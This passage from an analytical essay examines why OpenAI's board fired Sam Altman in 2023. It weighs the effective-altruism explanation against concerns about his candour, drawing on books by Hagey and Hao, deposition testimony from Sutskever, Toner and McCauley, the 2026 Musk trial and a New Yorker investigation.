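The same reasoning explains the interest in AI. If extinction would destroy the value of every future generation, even a tiny chance of it has an enormous negative expected value. MacAskill listed such existential risks as one of the movement's three main causes, alongside global health and ending factory farming.

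Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund helped push spending on AI safety research above $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, up from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. People on online forums encouraged others to take jobs at OpenAI and its competitors in order to watch over the companies from the inside. Hao describes a closed social world in which effective altruists in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived and slept with one another, and in which allegations of sexual harassment multiplied. After FTX collapsed, many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists, but she thinks the friendships, the vocabulary and the fear of AI survived.

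An opposing movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", began largely as a joke at effective altruism's expense and became a serious demand to build AI as fast as possible. People called the two sides Doomers and Boomers. Hao thinks they were "preaching from the same bible", because both were sure that artificial general intelligence was coming and thought their own side should control it.

Effective altruists could fairly object to parts of this portrait. Two of the three causes on MacAskill's list have nothing to do with AI, and Hao gives no figures for how closed the social circle was. Her description also fits the Bay Area better than it fits Toner, who worked at a university centre in Washington. And if the movement can still influence people who have given up the label, it is very hard to show that anybody was free of that influence.

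The most useful passage for understanding the firing is about Dario Amodei, who had already quit OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. He had seen Altman tell people what they wanted to hear and had found him less than open about a deal with Microsoft. Because Amodei believed that AI could devastate civilisation, he took this as "alarming, immoral behavior that could jeopardize the fate of humanity", where many people would have seen the usual manoeuvring of a Silicon Valley executive. According to Hao, more and more Doomers came to see Altman as Amodei did.

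### What Hao says moved the people who fired him

Hao's account of the firing centres on Sutskever. Her May 2025 excerpt in The Atlantic, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length, describes how, in the summer of 2023, he was convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close and spent half his time on safety. He told new researchers that OpenAI would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, to protect the core scientists from governments that would want the technology. One researcher who was there said Sutskever and others expected "literally, a rapture".

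He turned on Altman because of Altman's behaviour, not because of the bunker. According to people familiar with his thinking, he had concluded that this behaviour was slowing research and ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. He told three fellow directors that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". By then the board had found out that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the deployment safety board's rules.

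Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, wrote that the book puts much of the responsibility on Sutskever and Murati. In the article's summary, the two thought that Altman cared about paying the bills at the expense of transparency, but they moved too slowly and failed to win over other executives. When the company seemed about to collapse, Sutskever pleaded with the other directors to reconsider.

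Hao's division into Boomers and Doomers doesn't fit these people very well. She writes that Sutskever seemed to those around him "both boomer and doomer", and one of his two complaints was that research was going too slowly, which a Doomer would be unlikely to say. Her 2025 reporting is more convincing than the simple clash of camps in her November 2023 article because it shows that Sutskever had practical trouble with his boss as well as almost religious expectations of AI.

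### Where the books agree and differ

Neither Hagey nor Hao provides evidence that a director voted against Altman out of loyalty to effective altruism. Both trace the decisive push to Sutskever and Murati, and both say the directors already distrusted Altman by then. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had worked from separate sources, but only a few people could describe these conversations. Even so, Hao has little sympathy for either camp and no obvious reason to protect the movement's reputation.

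Hao makes the better case that beliefs about AI affected how people judged Altman's conduct. Somebody who expects AI to transform or end civilisation will be less willing to forgive a misleading answer about a safety review. She documents this influence for Amodei and, through the remark about the button, for Sutskever, but it remains a reasonable guess for Toner and McCauley.

Hagey gives more support to the idea that the EA explanation mainly served Altman's defenders, although Mowshowitz put it more strongly. Thiel's warning came before the firing, so at least one of Altman's powerful friends was already blaming effective altruists for trouble at OpenAI. When the directors refused to give their reasons, Altman's side had an explanation ready. Some of the people who repeated it may well have believed it.

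## Court documents, testimony and the New Yorker investigation, 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers used the firing as evidence because they wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and the directors who had removed him could testify about that.

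Reporters had relied mostly on unnamed sources who could choose what to tell them. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the participants had to answer questions under oath, including hostile ones. Musk's lawyers wanted testimony that Altman had lied, while OpenAI's lawyers had reason to seek testimony that the board had acted hastily and had friends at a competitor.

### Sutskever's memo

Lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. In the parts of the transcript that are public, Sutskever told Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against one another. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

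Sutskever had already told the directors all this in conversation, and they had asked him for screenshots to support it. He thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three independent directors. D'Angelo was the only one of them with no known tie to effective altruism apart from his business links to Moskovitz. Sutskever had not dealt with Toner often that year before he first spoke to her about Altman's management, and he had not seen much of McCauley either.

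He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, though he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible for most of that time. He therefore had the idea long before Toner published her paper in October 2023. He also disliked the paper, calling it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to have written, and testified that at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. Gwern, counting votes during the week of the crisis, assumed that Altman could get Sutskever's vote against Toner, and it seems that for a while he could have.

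The lawyers also showed Sutskever the Wall Street Journal excerpt by Hagey. He didn't know the article, had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. But he confirmed her claim that he had been waiting for the right moment to replace Altman, which he defined as when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of 2023 had produced that board. He corrected one point, Hagey's claim that he had expected employees to cheer the firing. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

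### What Sutskever had not checked

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever where each claim in the memo came from, and he repeatedly named Mira Murati. Most or all of the screenshots were hers. She also told him that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which she had heard from Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written, on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He said "it didn't occur to me" to ask Brockman.

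The gap matters most for the memo's accusation that Altman misreported what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, thought about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had suggested that the directors talk to several other employees, but he did not know whether they had.

"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he told Eddy. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. But when she asked whether he had learned any facts that changed his view, he said no.

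So the case against Altman depended heavily on one executive, which means the memo and the matching parts of Hagey's account do not confirm it independently. That does not make the case false, and screenshots of messages are better evidence than memories of them.

Sutskever thought the board had rushed the process because its members were "inexperienced" in board matters. WilmerHale had also found that the directors acted hastily. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. These interests gave him reasons to favor OpenAI, so his refusal to take back the charge of lying is more impressive than his criticism of the former board.

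### OpenAI's lawyer draws a line to Anthropic

Eddy also asked Sutskever about Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Sutskever said he had "vague knowledge" that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, and he believed that Open Philanthropy was, or used to be, associated with Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director. He confirmed that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, that she and Dario Amodei are brother and sister, and that both Amodeis work at Anthropic. He was not certain whether Karnofsky also had a connection with Anthropic, but believed that he had at some point.

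Her next question was about Toner's paper, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic.

Eddy did not mention effective altruism in this exchange, but she made the usual argument for the EA explanation, except that hers tied Toner to a competitor instead of a philosophy. The argument is weak. Most of the links are real, and Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei in 2017. But they only show that Toner once worked for an organisation whose head married into a family that later founded a competitor, not that she wanted to help that competitor. Sutskever could hardly confirm the first link, and his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time.

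One complaint in Sutskever's memo fits poorly with the view that Anthropic's influence was behind the firing. It concerned the period when Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, still worked at OpenAI and wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing these conditions. He told Eddy that, as far as he knew, they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

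### The merger call and the remark about the mission

Eddy had better material from after the firing. Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, the directors discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, and a second call followed with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic.

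Anthropic's leaders were excited about a merger but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" and Toner as the most supportive. The Information, reporting on the deposition when it came out, noted that a merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* reproduced Toner's reply on social media. "This part is false," she wrote. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen." She also disputed Sutskever's recollection "that board members other than him were supportive of a merge". Marketing AI Institute had said that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he had not gone that far.

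Toner did not deny that the call took place. Even if Sutskever's account is accurate, the call is poor evidence of why the board fired Altman, because it came after the firing, when the directors were looking for somebody to run a company whose staff were in revolt. The Amodeis had held senior jobs at OpenAI until 2020 and were obvious people to ask. A message from before 17 November in which a director discussed the merger would be stronger evidence, but nobody has produced one. Eddy asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic in November, and Sutskever said he had only heard speculation.

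He also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly. Toner's post about the merger does not address this remark.

Nobody needs effective altruism to reach the view in this remark, though it sounds like proof to people who already suspected the board of fanaticism. OpenAI had told its investors in 2019 that its duty to its Charter came before their money, and a charity set up to make AI safe can coherently conclude that it would do more good by closing than by carrying on. Sutskever could imagine "extreme circumstances" in which closing would be right, but he thought November 2023 was definitely not such a case. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and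 billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes him saying that he changed sides because he feared OpenAI "would be destroyed".

### Toner's and McCauley's depositions

In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions that Toner and McCauley gave in 2025. The deposition passages that Heath selected contain a good deal about who would sit on the board, but no questions about effective altruism.

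Toner named four AI safety specialists whom the board had considered as new directors: Ajeya Cotra, Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. She agreed that Altman had stalled and contributed significantly to a deadlock. His candidates mostly had "a commercial startup background".

This list is some of the best documentary support for the idea that effective altruism mattered in the boardroom. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, and Christiano had advised it. Altman could reasonably have noticed that the search for a safety expert kept turning up people with ties to the same funder. But few people in 2023 had long experience of AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the field.

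The dispute over board seats had also started before anyone complained about Toner. She testified that in April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. But the directors had already agreed that a director would have to leave only if he or she was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, was not doing that. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director caused confusion inside OpenAI.

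Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo about it first. She later learned that Altman had either not had the conversation or had used it only to complain that Poe, Quora's chatbot platform, used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. That is her interpretation, and she had since been a target herself. Still, if Altman tried to remove D'Angelo in April and Toner in the autumn, the board-control explanation fits both cases better, because effective altruism was not a trait the two directors shared.

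Toner also corrected a detail in Hagey's story about the OpenAI Startup Fund. Other guests at a dinner had asked D'Angelo how the fund worked; he had not just overheard a conversation there. He emailed the board to find out, which is how the directors learned that Altman owned the fund.

Toner also described an episode that had not been reported before. Will Hurd had left the board to run for president, and Altman expected him to return. According to Toner, Altman still proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign, but dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate. She took the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence".

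In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer read out six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the firing. Five were already in Hagey's account: the failure to add a safety expert, the GPT-4 enhancements, the test in India, the remark about Toner that Altman attributed to McCauley, and the GPT-4 Turbo review. The sixth was the launch of ChatGPT, which Toner had complained about in 2024.

McCauley agreed to a lawyer's list of incidents, which is weaker evidence than listing them herself because it doesn't show which incidents mattered most or what else belonged on the list. On GPT-4 Turbo, she said the directors had seen "screenshots to that effect", which probably also came from Murati. But she knew firsthand whether she had said that Toner should go, and she swore that Altman had misrepresented her.

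McCauley also doubted that Bret Taylor, one of the two new directors who oversaw WilmerHale's review, could be impartial. Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the firing, and she recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever, asked a similar question about Taylor and Summers, said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

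### The trial

The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and jurors watched about an hour of Toner's deposition. Lopatto (2026), live-blogging for The Verge, reported her remark that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so nobody has a clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. Toner thought the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Her concerns here were about product testing, very different from those behind Sutskever's talk of a bunker.

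McCauley's video followed on 7 May. She said the board was concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said the directors had "real doubs that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and had heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. She connected this with safety, since the board depended on Altman for information and she thought the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". She added that after the firing, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

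Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2024 she had accused the old board of making her a scapegoat, but under oath she confirmed the substance of the complaint about Altman. Her part in the firing remained unclear. Lawler and Lopatto (2026) linked to an article by their colleague Hayden Field, who concluded that Murati's records "mostly confuse her own story".

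Toner's explanation was that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind", a line that Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* highlighted. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors also saw texts from the days after the firing, in which Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

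Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and stood by his role in the firing. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. A text message from Lightcap in the unsealed exhibits had put Sutskever's vested shares at $4 billion in November 2023. He had testified that he wasn't worried about losing that money, though a sceptic could suspect that he changed sides to protect it. But he had put it at risk in the first place, which is hard to explain unless he meant what he wrote about Altman.

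Altman took the stand the next day. Molo reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied, misled or deceived people. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Taylor had told reporters nearly the same thing in 2024. Altman's account is much closer to the candour explanation than to the EA explanation, since he and his accusers agreed that the directors had stopped trusting him but disagreed about whether they had good reason.

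Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, to assume that a chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about it. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such a chief executive, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever had never checked these claims.

The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 19 May 2026), and Musk announced that he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict does not settle the question of the directors' motives, because jurors had to decide whether the defendants had wronged Musk. They could have believed all of Toner's and McCauley's testimony and still found against him.

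### Farrow and Marantz on Altman's allies

On 6 April, a few weeks before the trial, The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The reporters discussed it with the legal scholar Kate Klonick on a podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*).

The New Yorker investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which it called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). People close to Altman had doubted whether he could be trusted to run the company and whether he should lead the development of such a powerful technology. The second doubt goes further than an ordinary complaint about a boss, and Hao had found the same doubt in Sutskever's remark about the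 button. Amodei's notes need more caution than Sutskever's because Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

Farrow and Marantz report about seventy pages of material from Sutskever, while the memo discussed in his deposition is 52 pages long. The two figures probably refer to different sets of documents. Sutskever also sent the board a separate memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not received when they questioned him, and that memo could account for the difference.

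The article also gives evidence of how the EA explanation spread. Farrow and Marantz report that Chris Lehane, a political strategist on Altman's side, and Reid Hoffman, the former OpenAI director, both invoked effective altruism in connection with the firing. Neither man had a vote in November 2023, and Lehane's job was to help Altman win. Hoffman had served with Toner and McCauley for more than a year, so he may have formed an honest opinion of them, but he had left the board months before Sutskever wrote his memo. Their remarks, Thiel's warning at dinner and the executives' Slack messages of 15 November show that people around Altman were talking about effective altruists before and after the firing, while the directors who could have answered them kept silent.
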